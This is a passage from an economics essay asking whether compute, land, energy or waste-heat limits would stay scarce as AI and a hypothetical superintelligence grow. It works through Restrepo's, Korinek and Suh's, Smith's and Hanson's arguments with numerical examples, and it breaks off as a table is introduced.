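An input that can be manufactured can still run short when its supply responds slowly to a higher price. In any one month, this looks just like a shortage of an input whose supply is fixed. The chipmaker SK Hynix cannot double its output within a few months, just as a landowner cannot double the size of a field. But the chipmaker's extra income lasts only until new supply arrives, which is why economists call it a quasi-rent.

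| Input | What would add supply | Type of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and packaging | New production lines, with TSMC's packaging capacity due to double by 2028 | Slow |
| Memory | New factories, many of them due in 2028 | Slow |
| Grid connections | Power lines, transformers, turbines and permits | Slow |
| Refined gallium and rare earths | Refineries outside China | Slow |
| Water | Very little in a given river basin, though users can move or economise | Fixed locally |
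| Land | Nothing | Fixed, but rarely limiting so far |

The worst shortages of 2025 and 2026 all happened because supply was slow to expand. The history of memory chips supports this, because shortages used to end in gluts when manufacturers built too many factories. Land has no such cycle, since nobody can overproduce it. Kwak expects supply and demand for memory chips to become "more balanced" after 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030*.

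An input can remain scarce for years even as its supply grows, if demand grows faster. The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's capacity to make DRAM to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. The record for the largest single site would grow more than tenfold in two years if it doubled every seven months. The comparison is only a loose illustration, because the largest site can grow faster than the industry as a whole.

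### From 2026 to a superintelligence

Today's shortages are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would lack. Much of the waiting in 2026 came from human rules and decisions, such as permits, elections, export bans and manufacturers' reluctance to build for demand that might vanish. A superintelligence that controlled its own supply chain would face few of these. It might also design a memory factory that takes three months to build instead of three years, which would quickly end the memory shortage, unless its demand grew even faster than its factories could supply.

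Prices in 2026 also reflect how little time buyers have had to adapt. A company that has ordered processors designed for HBM must buy HBM at almost any price. Engineers might design machines that need much less of it if they had ten years. The elasticity of substitution is usually higher over long periods, so a year of soaring prices is a poor guide to the long-run elasticity.

The biggest difference is scale. AI has so far grown inside an economy that supplies most of its raw materials to other users, so it can expand by taking a slightly larger share. This kind of growth can't continue for long at the present pace. If the power record for a single site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, one site would need a terawatt in a little over eight years, more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Long before then, either the doubling would stop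 or builders would be competing for fuel, sunlight and places to release heat, none of which was among the main shortages of 2026.

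## Would compute stay scarce?

Chips were scarce in 2026 because factories couldn't keep up with demand. Some economic theory suggests that compute would stay scarce even after the world had built a million times more of it, and that nearly all income would go to the owners of compute. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) makes the best case for this, using a model in which compute can do any job.

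### An economy that runs on compute

Restrepo starts from a list of every kind of work that helps to produce something of value, from growing food to playing music. The economy's supply of each kind is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here ω is the kind of work, L is the number of people doing it and Q is the compute used for it. α is the amount of compute needed to do one person's work. If α is 3 for nursing, three units of compute can do the work of one nurse. An infinite α means that compute can't replace people in that kind of work at all. Output depends on all the kinds of work together and has constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

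Restrepo then assumes that AGI arrives, meaning that α becomes finite for every kind of work, and that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without bound. Physical jobs are included, because his "compute" covers the energy and machinery that computers would need to do them. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode with Fradkin, Benzell says "robots" would be a better name for it. Restrepo treats even a therapist's human touch as a high α, which enough compute could make up for.

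He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work or its value also grows forever. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary. The economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it, and its price would not rise without limit. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

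Very little work may be supplementary under Restrepo's definition. Benzell proposes that work is a bottleneck when its elasticity of substitution with other work is one or less. But if the elasticity is two and the amount of one kind of work is fixed, a hundredfold increase in output still raises the value of another hour of that work tenfold, and the value keeps rising with output. Restrepo's definition therefore makes that work a bottleneck, even though its share of total income shrinks.

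### Why compute never becomes cheap in the model

To illustrate the model, suppose each unit of output takes one unit of repair work and one unit of medical work. Replacing one person takes one unit of compute in repair and three in medicine. There are 12 people, and each can do either job.

| Compute | Output | Price of a unit of compute | Wage per person | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
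| 0 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 67% |
| 100 | 34 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 259 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3.5% |

The first machines go into repair, where they replace the most people, and those people move into medicine. With 12 units of compute, machines do all the repair work and people do all the medical work. If people kept doing all the medical work, extra machines would be useless, because 12 people can supply only 12 units of medicine. To produce more, the economy has to put machines into medicine too. Restrepo concludes, for the same reason, that compute eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work.

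From then on, a unit of output takes four units of compute, and each person saves three by working in medicine. Output is

Y = (Q + 3 × 12) / 4

Before this point, the economy needed people in order to use its machines. Afterwards, people are simply an addition to the stock of compute. Restrepo proves that the same thing happens whatever the details of production, as long as his assumptions hold. In the long run,

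Y = A × (Q + H) + N

where A is the price of compute, H is the compute that would replace the people who work alongside machines, and N is what people add through supplementary work that machines don't do. Someone who works alongside machines earns A times the compute they save in the most demanding job they can do. Someone in supplementary work earns less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise an employer would buy the compute.

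As compute grows without bound, its share of income approaches one, but its price stops falling. In the example, the price drops from a half to a quarter and stays there, whether the economy has a hundred units of compute or a billion. The price holds because machines can do everything that production requires, so a thousand times as much compute eventually produces about a thousand times as much output. Compute therefore stays scarce forever in this economy, even though its supply grows every year.

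Restrepo's result depends on his assumption of constant returns. *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), points out that his measure of output combines what the economy makes with how much people value it. The assumption therefore implies that consumers never get enough. A lone AI would value compute in the same way only if its utility were linear in output.

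### How much compute is a person worth?

Restrepo compares computers with human brains to estimate how soon people's share of income would shrink. He puts the economy's peak computing capacity at 10²¹ FLOP/s and a person's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, though elsewhere in the chapter he gives 10¹⁶ as the low end for a brain.

If each person's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 8 billion people supply 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is 8,000 times Restrepo's figure for computers. The human share would fall to 10% once machines supplied nine times as much as people, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Restrepo thinks compute could reach 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s in the long run, an estimate he takes from Bostrom. That would make the human share negligible on any estimate of the brain's computing power, but it is far more compute than Earth could power.

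Restrepo's figure for today's computers is out of date because it comes from an estimate of graphics and AI chips in early 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, the rate used in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, this comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, or 20 times Restrepo's figure. The total would be about twice as high at the lower precision Epoch AI uses to compare chips.

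According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The table shows how long the stock would have to keep tripling annually after that for the human share to fall to 10%.

| FLOP/s per person | Machine compute needed | Multiple of the 2025 stock | Years of tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 7.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 9.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3.6 million | 13.7 |

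This growth would be hard to sustain for so long. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, spending would equal about two fifths of today's world output in 2033 and ten times today's world output by 2039. An economy like the present one might just be able to supply the compute implied by the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, but supplying the amount implied by the highest would require AI to have made the economy far larger first.

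The brain is also a poor guide to α, because an AI may need many more or many fewer calculations than a brain to do the same job. Better algorithms reduce the number. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. If a superintelligence found another thousandfold improvement that applied to all work, a person's labour would be worth a thousandth as much compute as before, even with no new chips.

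Wages in the model are just as uncertain. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a worker who saves 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would earn $2 an hour, and one who saves 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would earn $2,000.

### Machines can make more compute

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model leaves out chip factories and the cost of building chips. In a real economy, companies can make more chips, so Korinek expects chips to become cheaper.

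In a 2026 conversation with Imas on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, says that nothing has yet been completely automated if one counts the whole supply chain. A factory may have no workers on its assembly line, but people built its machines and mined the metal. Across all those stages, about half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics still ends up as wages. Trammell expects machines to eventually run some supply chains from beginning to end. The price of a chip would then include no wages, and the machines that make chips would be cheap to copy.

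He imagines that one robot can turn into 100 robots in a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. The return on investment is enormous when measured in robots, but each robot buys far fewer ballet performances than it did a year earlier. Compute could likewise become cheaper relative to anything machines can't multiply, including land.

For most of the history of computing, prices fell, which fits this argument. Trammell offers a pessimistic version of Moore's law, the regular improvement in chips: "every 18 months, the value of computation halves." Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. People kept finding new uses for computers, but not fast enough to keep the price from falling.

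More recently, prices have risen. Patel says that an H100 costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, whereas chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Patel says rents have risen because smarter models can do more valuable work on the same chip. Imas says the ultimate question is how quickly people will find new uses for compute. We can't tell from a few years of rising rents, because rents would also rise if chip factories were slow to increase production.

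Restrepo's conclusion that compute takes all the income can still be right even if compute is reproducible. In his model, output comes from compute and from labour that compute could replace, so there is no scarcer input relative to which compute could become cheap. Suppose a chip makes a quarter of a unit of output each year and costs a tenth of a unit to build. It pays for itself in about five months, and anyone with some savings can build another. The owners of chips might receive 99% of all income, but this would be because they had saved and built so much, and none of it would be rent.

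Benzell concludes that growth in this economy depends on how much of its output it reinvests. A latecomer can buy a new chip and earn the same return as everyone else, which would not be true if a fixed factor limited growth.

### What compute itself needs

Thompson and colleagues object that constant returns to labour and compute alone may be too strong an assumption. Doubling both might not double output if, for example, the economy can't also double its supply of rare minerals. They say AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as human labour for Restrepo's results to hold.

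The objection matters a great deal in the small economy with 12 people. Suppose the chips and algorithms stay the same, but each unit of compute needs a kilowatt of power, and the economy has 1,000 units of compute and only 500 kilowatts. Half of the compute sits idle, and output is 134 instead of 259. Another unit of compute would add nothing, so the price of compute is zero. Another kilowatt would add a quarter of a unit of output, so the owners of power stations receive the 125 units that would otherwise go to the owners of compute.

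Restrepo anticipates this objection and replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of other limiting factors, such as land and energy. AGI could help people build power stations or grow the same food on less land. But his results require these supplies to grow without limit and at least as fast as compute, and his model doesn't show that they could.

Thompson and colleagues also want the model to explain the growth of compute, since that growth may slow on its own. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. If hardware and algorithms both stopped improving, twice as much computing power would cost about twice as much. Building more might then no longer be worth the money, and the amount of compute could level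 off while people still did many jobs.

Growth could also be much faster than Restrepo assumes. In an extension of the model, AI does scientific research, and output grows at a rate of

g(Y) = g(Q) × (1 + 1/β)

where g(Q) is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15%. Restrepo concludes that AI research need not cause an explosion in growth, which would require an explosion in compute.

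But his model fixes the growth rate of compute in advance, so discoveries can't lead to better chip factories. If they could, research would speed up the growth of compute, which would allow more research. Fradkin remarks that nothing in the argument prevents an automated factory from tripling itself within a week. For a superintelligence that is good at engineering, this omission could matter more than the slowdown in microprocessors. Faster growth would also mean the economy reached the limits set by energy or materials sooner.

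### Would scarce compute protect human jobs?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues that scarce compute could keep people in well-paid work even if AI became better at every job. His argument uses comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less to do that job than other producers would.

Smith imagines a unit of compute that can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up the more valuable engineering, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human, even though the AI is a far better doctor. The argument depends on there being a resource that limits AI but not people. Smith thinks compute is such a resource, because its supply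 will always be finite and human brains don't use any.

Restrepo's model suggests that this arrangement is temporary if both kinds of work are bottlenecks. As compute grows, the economy gets more engineering while the supply of human doctors stays the same. Another hour of engineering becomes less valuable relative to another appointment, until it is worth using compute for both. The human doctor, who is a fifth as productive in appointments as a unit of compute, then earns a fifth of that unit's price. Restrepo adds that the theory of comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise completely. When a large country trades with a small one, the large one may produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

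Smith and Restrepo disagree most clearly about the price of compute. Smith expects the opportunity cost of using AI to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would let wages rise too. In Restrepo's model, total spending on compute rises without limit, but the price of each unit settles at a constant. A larger economy has more uses for compute, but it also has more compute. Restrepo's argument is stronger unless something stops the supply of compute from keeping up with its uses. If Restrepo is right, wages would level off while the economy kept growing.

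Wages might still level off higher than they were before. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model can't be lower than in an economy without compute. In the proof, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce things in the old way. They could earn at least as much there as before, so in competitive markets they must earn at least that much outside it. In the small economy, the 12 people would make 6 units of output on their own, but they earn 9 in total once machines do both kinds of work.

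That comparison is with a world that has no automation at all. Thompson and colleagues doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. In one scenario from a model Korinek built with Donghyun Suh, AI can do all work within 20 years, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Workers today can earn a premium because some of their tasks have no substitute, and Restrepo agrees that they would lose it when the last of those tasks became automatable.

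People in the zone without AGI also need land, energy and materials, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if other finite resources limit output. He answers that people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce factors would still rise, because people own those factors too. This depends on people keeping that ownership, and someone who owns only their labour may not benefit. Benzell gives the example of people who might plan to live by cutting wood in the forest, but a powerful AI might need the wood first.

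Korinek replies to Smith that comparative advantage means two parties can gain from trading with each other, but doesn't determine how much each will gain. Korinek's example is horses, which have always had a comparative advantage over humans in some kinds of work but lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine. Smith attributes that decline to the city land that stables took up and the human effort that horses required, both of which people could use more profitably.

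Smith accepts that something similar could happen to humans if energy were the limit on AI, because people need energy too. If every extra kilowatt could become more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because of Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much, so the rising cost must come from obstacles specific to making chips.

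This is reasonable evidence about the past, but those obstacles include the skill and labour needed to make ever smaller circuits. A superintelligence could supply both, and as it got better at making chips, their scarcity would protect people less.

In 2026 Smith republished the essay with a preface that is closer to his critics' position. He now writes that the main economic danger is that AI will take too much land and energy, and he favours laws to limit how much of them data centres can use. The argument from comparative advantage depends on a limit of this kind, but this one would exist only because governments had imposed it.

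### When a shortage of compute is a shortage of something else

A legal limit on data centres would make permits scarce rather than chips. Suppose a government issues permits for only a million chips, and each chip in use earns $20,000 a year more than it costs to build and run. That extra income is a rent on the permit, because someone who owned chips but had no permits would get none of it.

Compute itself is the scarce input when nothing can increase its supply in time, as in the chip shortage of 2026. A superintelligence might face this kind of shortage at the start of rapid growth. If one machine could become 100 within a year, as in Trammell's example, losing one now would mean having 100 fewer next year. An AI could therefore value its first chips very highly even if it expected that in a few years it would have more chips than it could power.

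Over longer periods, the price of compute depends on the cost of making and running chips. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2, of which 15 cents pays for electricity and 5 cents for land and raw materials. The other $1.80 pays for wages, machinery and profit. If machines run the whole supply chain and can build copies of themselves cheaply, that $1.80 might fall to 5 cents, and the total price to 25 cents.

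People and AIs would then want far more chips. If that demand made electricity ten times as expensive, an hour of compute would cost $1.60, nearly as much as before, and 94% of that would pay for electricity. Buyers might still call compute scarce, but another chip factory would not help. If land or a rare metal became expensive instead, most of the price of compute would go to the owners of that land or metal.

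The same is true of a superintelligence that plans alone and buys nothing. If it can turn energy and materials into a new chip within a day, an extra chip is worth only the energy and materials needed to build one, plus the benefit of having the chip a day sooner.

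## Would land become the scarce resource?

Once machines can build more chips, the price of compute depends mostly on the things that machines can't build. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the view that people will eventually earn an income only by owning "some GPUs, power plants, or land." Of GPUs (the chips that run most AI systems), power plants and land, only land is in fixed supply.

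### Why income might go to landowners

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, sets out the argument with a standard production function:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is output, A is technology, L is labour (including AIs that can do any job), K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to one, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Barnett imagines an exact copy of the Earth, with every worker, tool and plot of land. The two Earths together would produce twice as much as one.

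An economy can copy its workers and tools but not its land. If c, land's share of income, is 0.1 and the economy doubles its labour and capital on the same land, output rises by only 87%. Each worker and machine then earns about 7% less, while the rent on every plot of land rises by 87%.

Other inputs could limit growth before land does. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that physical capital will become the bottleneck once human thinking is no longer essential to production. Barnett considers this possible in the short term. Doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and many permits, whereas the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. But more railways can be built, so a shortage of them should end once machines can lay track quickly, while the amount of land would stay the same.

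Korinek expects land to rise in value as the economy grows and other inputs multiply. High land prices have led people to use less land, for example by building skyscrapers, and may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. Energy and raw materials are also limited, but he expects us to get better at obtaining both and at turning one into the other, for example through nuclear fusion. Since mass and energy are equivalent, matter (or energy) may be the last fixed factor in the universe.

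Korinek doesn't estimate how expensive land would have to become before each of these steps was worth taking. Developers have little reason to build a skyscraper while the field next door is cheap. Similarly, there is little reason to move machines off Earth while there is still room for taller buildings.

### What a fixed factor does to growth and wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add a fixed factor to a model in which machines gradually take over human tasks. They call it M, for minerals or matter, though their examples of fixed factors also include land, space and sunlight. Once machines do so many tasks that labour is no longer scarcer than capital, output is

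Y = A (K + L)^α M^(1−α)

K now includes compute, robots and power plants. The fixed factor's share of income is 1 − α, which Korinek and Suh set at 10% in their illustration.

Without M, a fully automated economy could keep growing just by building machines, as in Restrepo's model, but with M, each new machine adds less than the one before. Owners add machines only while a new one earns enough to cover wear and make saving worthwhile. In the paper's simulations, machines lose 10% of their value a year and savers want a 4% return on top of that, so a machine has to earn 14% of its cost each year. When the return falls to that level, owners only replace worn-out machines, and growth stops.

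The smaller the fixed factor's share of income, the more growth is possible before that point. Suppose machines at first earn twice the minimum return. If the fixed factor receives 10% of income, the combined stock of machines and labour can grow about a thousandfold (2¹⁰) before the return falls by half, to the minimum. With a 5% share, the stock can grow about a millionfold, and with a 30% share, about tenfold.

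Wages do worse. In the version without M, wages can rise forever if the hardest tasks take long enough to automate. With M, owners eventually stop adding machines, but automation continues until there are enough machines to do the remaining work at the margin. Wages then fall to what a machine earns for the same work. In a simulation where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarcer than machines after 25.

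These results assume that technology stays constant apart from automation. If A doubled, the return on machines would double, and the stock of machines could grow another thousandfold before the return fell back to its earlier level. Continuing discoveries could therefore delay the end of growth for a long time.

Barnett expects innovation to offset the shortage of land and energy at first, but he thinks it will eventually run into physical limits, after which the shortage will push wages down. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence might reach the limits sooner by making most of the useful discoveries quickly.

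### How much of income land would take

In Korinek and Suh's model, the owners of M always receive 10% of income, however large the economy becomes. This is because they chose a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that such functions fix the shares of capital and labour in advance, and that real elasticities rarely equal one.

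The share could be very different with another elasticity. Suppose land receives 5% of income and reproducible capital receives the rest. Capital then grows a hundredfold while land and technology stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution is a constant σ, the new shares satisfy

land's share / capital's share = (5/95) × 100^((1−σ)/σ)

| Elasticity (σ) | Land's share of income | Growth in output | Growth in rent per hectare | Return on a machine, compared with before |
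|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 17-fold | 282-fold | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 79-fold | 79-fold | 79% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 91-fold | Nearly 10-fold | 96% |

Five per cent is a plausible starting point for land's share of US output. A BloombergQuint (2017) article cites an estimate that all the land in the 48 contiguous states was worth about $23 trillion in 2009, or 160% of that year's output. If that land earned 3% of its value a year, its owners would have received just under 5% of output.

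Rent per hectare rises in all three cases. When the elasticity is two, land's share of income falls by about nine tenths, but rent per hectare rises nearly tenfold. Land could therefore be more expensive for a superintelligence than it is for people today, even if landowners received almost none of the economy's income.

The 84% land share in the first row would be hard to reach, because hardly anyone would keep building machines as their return fell to 3% of its old level. If owners stopped when the return had halved, capital would have grown about ninefold, and land would receive about a third of income. An AI that planned alone might keep building, but with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited capital could raise output only 20-fold.

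Technology that saves land limits the rise in land's share. If capital grows a hundredfold but each hectare becomes ten times as productive, capital grows only tenfold relative to the land's productive capacity. With an elasticity of 0.5, land's share then rises from 5% to about 34%. If each hectare becomes a hundred times as productive, the share stays at 5%.

No one knows the right elasticity of substitution for an economy run by AI. Even the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have studied much more, is "empirically contested" and may not be a stable feature of the economy, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026).

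The history of land rents doesn't settle the question either. Before the nineteenth century, growing populations had to live off nearly the same amount of farmland, and rents in northwestern Europe rose relative to wages. In the nineteenth century, wages began to rise relative to rents, and land's share of income shrank as industry grew. That decline is consistent with an elasticity above one, but land's share could also have fallen with an elasticity below one, because farmers learned to grow more food per hectare, coal replaced firewood, and ships brought grain from other continents.

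More recently, land seems to have regained some of its lost share. *Most of the modern rise in the capital share is land* cites a 2015 study by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the long-run rise in capital's share of income came mostly from housing, and that the share was roughly flat without it. Buildings earn part of that income, but houses in expensive cities cost so much largely because of the land under them. The article defends the ideas of Henry George, a nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax land, and it acknowledges a competing explanation for the decline in labour's share, the growth of "superstar firms" that can charge far more than their costs.

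### Land that people want for themselves

Korinek, Suh and Barnett treat land as an input to production. People also want land to live on, and the rule in Song's preprint of September 2026, that automation raises land rents only if it lowers total spending on automated goods, is about land of this kind. In the simplest case,

rent on land = k × (total resources − spending on automated goods)

where k measures how much people care about land compared with everything else they buy outside the automated sector. Suppose k is one half, and people spend 40 of their 100 units of resources on automated goods. The rent on land is 30. If automation makes those goods so cheap that people spend only 20 on them, the rent rises to 40. If the lower price tempts them to spend 60, the rent falls to 20.

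Whether land rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of automated goods. If having 1% more of them reduces the value of another unit by more than 1%, people spend less on them and rent rises, while a smaller reduction has the opposite effect. People may tire of automated household appliances fairly quickly, but an AI designed to prove as many theorems as possible may always have a use for more compute.

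In Song's model, the AI's unlimited demand for compute would lower the rent on land because automated goods require no land. Real data centres and solar farms do require it, so an AI that buys more compute also has to bid for land. Song's result fits competition for homes much better than competition for sites for data centres and solar farms.

Song reports using AI extensively and says that a person still had to do a final check of all the proofs before submission. The more complicated results, such as the proof that the economy has only one equilibrium, therefore deserve more caution than the formula for rent.

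In Song's simulations, better technology cuts the rent on a fixed stock of chips from 64 to almost nothing in one case, but raises it from 446 to 607 in another, where the chips put a firm ceiling on output. Land can resemble either case. A builder who needs more office space can put 50 floors on one hectare. Land used for solar panels is much closer to the second case, because panels can't produce more energy than the sunlight that reaches them, and a second layer underneath would be in the shade.

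### Land for sunlight and heat

Sunlight at ground level averages a little under 200 watts per square metre over day and night, all seasons and all weather. Commercial solar panels turn roughly a fifth of it into electricity, and solar farms need space between the rows. If a solar farm yields an average of 10 watts per square metre, covering all of the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land would supply about 1,500 terawatts. That is roughly 75 times the 20 terawatts or so that humanity uses today in all forms.

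This total includes Antarctica, mountains, forests, farms and cities. Covering a tenth of the land with panels would supply about 7.5 times present energy use. Better panels could increase the yield several times, and floating panels could use the oceans, which cover more than twice the area of land.

On the same assumption, running OpenAI's planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at full power on solar energy would take about 500 square kilometres of panels, 19 times the campus's own area. Today's data centres need much less land because most of their electricity comes from other sources.

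How soon energy use would reach 75 times its present level depends on how fast the economy grows. If energy use grows by 2% a year, it would take about 220 years. At 18% a year, the rate of economic growth in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, it would take 26 years.

In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson considers an economy of "ems", computer models of particular human brains that can do the same work as the original people. Because factories could make ems as quickly as they made machines, the economy might double every month or faster. Hanson thinks ems would have enormous room to grow before Earth ran short of real estate and raw materials.

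That room might not last long, because energy use that doubled every month would grow 75-fold in a little over six months. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extrapolates roughly from earlier eras to suggest that the em era would last only a year or two, and 12 monthly doublings would make the economy about 4,000 times larger. Hanson also expects ems to use very efficient hardware, so their energy use could grow more slowly than their economy. Even so, land could stay plentiful through most of such an economy's growth and then become scarce within months.

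Solar farms would also compete with food crops for land. Barnett worries that a growing population of AIs could bid up the price of land until people could no longer afford to eat on their wages. He guesses about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years.

A rough calculation shows why AIs might be able to outbid farmers for land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels yielding 10 watts per square metre would supply 20 kilowatts from that area, or about 200 times the energy in one person's food. If an AI could do a person's job on the same power as a human body, the land that feeds one worker could run about 200 AI workers. Current AI hardware may need much more power for some jobs, but Barnett argues that AIs could eventually do more work than people with the same amount of energy.

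Technology could also reduce this conflict. If a factory could turn electricity into food at 10% efficiency, feeding one person would take about a kilowatt, which 100 square metres of panels could supply. That is a twentieth of current cropland per person. People without land or savings would still have to pay for the electricity, and its price would depend on what AIs were willing to pay.

Nuclear power could supply the same amount of energy as solar panels from much less land. But nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can shed only through its surface, so even a nuclear-powered economy would have a limited area for releasing heat.

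### Land near other machines

The most expensive land today is expensive mainly because of what surrounds it. The BloombergQuint article says land appears to matter more to the British economy than to the Dutch one, even though the Netherlands is much more densely populated. It suggests this is because the Netherlands has spread its best jobs among several cities, while Britain's most productive work is concentrated in London.

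Hanson also expects ems to pay to be near each other. When a modern city doubles its population, productivity tends to rise by about 10% per person, but traffic congestion costs rise by 34%. Ems could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so they would get the benefits of a large city with much less traffic. He concludes that most ems would live in a few huge, dense cities, or perhaps just one.

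The speed of light would limit how far apart fast minds could be and still interact without a noticeable delay. Hanson's "kilo-em", an emulated human brain running 1,000 times as fast as a biological one, needs to be within about 15 kilometres of anyone it meets in virtual reality. A signal takes at least 100 microseconds to travel that distance and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to a kilo-em. Over longer distances, the delay would start to exceed the em's reaction time.

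Only about 700 square kilometres of land lie within 15 kilometres of any point. Minds that ran twice as fast would have to be within half that distance of each other, which leaves a quarter of the area. Minds that ran a million times as fast as a human brain would have to be within 15 metres of each other. A faster AI would therefore have less useful land around it, even if the rest of the planet were empty.

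*Infrastructure*, a chapter of Hanson's book, predicts that high rents would lead ems to build city centres taller and deeper underground. They would also use computers that perform more operations per cubic metre there, even if these cost more than bulkier machines. Computers packed so tightly would be hard to cool. Hanson estimates that cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume, bringing in a slurry of ice and carrying out nearly boiling water.

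Hanson's cities depend on ems being copies of human brains that work in teams and talk to each other constantly. A superintelligence designed differently might split its work into parts that rarely need to communicate. An AI proving many unrelated theorems, for example, could use data centres on different continents and would have little reason to pay extra for a central location.

The supply of good locations can also grow, unlike the supply of sunlight on land. A company that moved alone to an empty desert would lose contact with its customers and suppliers, so it pays high rent to stay in the city. A superintelligence that controlled the company, its customers and its suppliers could move them all at once and build a new city wherever land, power and cooling were cheapest. It would still have to decide which machines to put in the center, where space would be limited.

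If fast minds do need to stay close together, room beyond Earth would also be less useful to them. A signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, which would feel like 43 minutes to a kilo-em. Hanson adds that even crossing a city would seem very slow to kilo-ems, which would strongly discourage space travel. Such minds might pay extremely high rents on Earth before taking the step in Korinek's sequence that leads off the planet.

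## How much energy can be used on Earth?

Machines that stayed on Earth would be limited to the energy available there. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, about 8,500 times the 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) that humanity uses. Energy use would match that sunlight after 13 doublings, which would take about 300 years at 3% annual growth, or 13 years if use doubled every year.

Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect about 30% of the sunlight back into space. The remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts warms the planet, drives the weather and feeds plants. Nuclear reactors could supply additional energy, so sunlight doesn't set a firm limit on energy use. The heat produced by using all this energy is a harder limit to avoid.

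### Waste heat

Almost all the energy used on Earth ends up as heat, and only a little stays stored in products such as refined aluminium. A chip turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a car's fuel ends up warming the engine, brakes, road and air. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light, and it has to become warmer to radiate more.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much warmer. In simplified notation, their formula is

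ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15 °C). F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, and Q is the heat that technology adds. The exponent is one quarter because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small rise in temperature radiates away much more heat.

Waste heat (Q) now adds only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have released. Waste heat stops when power use stops, while carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after a power station has closed. Waste heat therefore limits how much power an economy can use at once, not how much energy it can use over its whole history.

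If technology added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the extra heating would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of raising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by half. Across the whole planet, this heat would amount to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times present energy use. Energy use would have to double only about six times to reach that level.

The table uses Balbi and Lingam's formula to extend this to higher temperatures.

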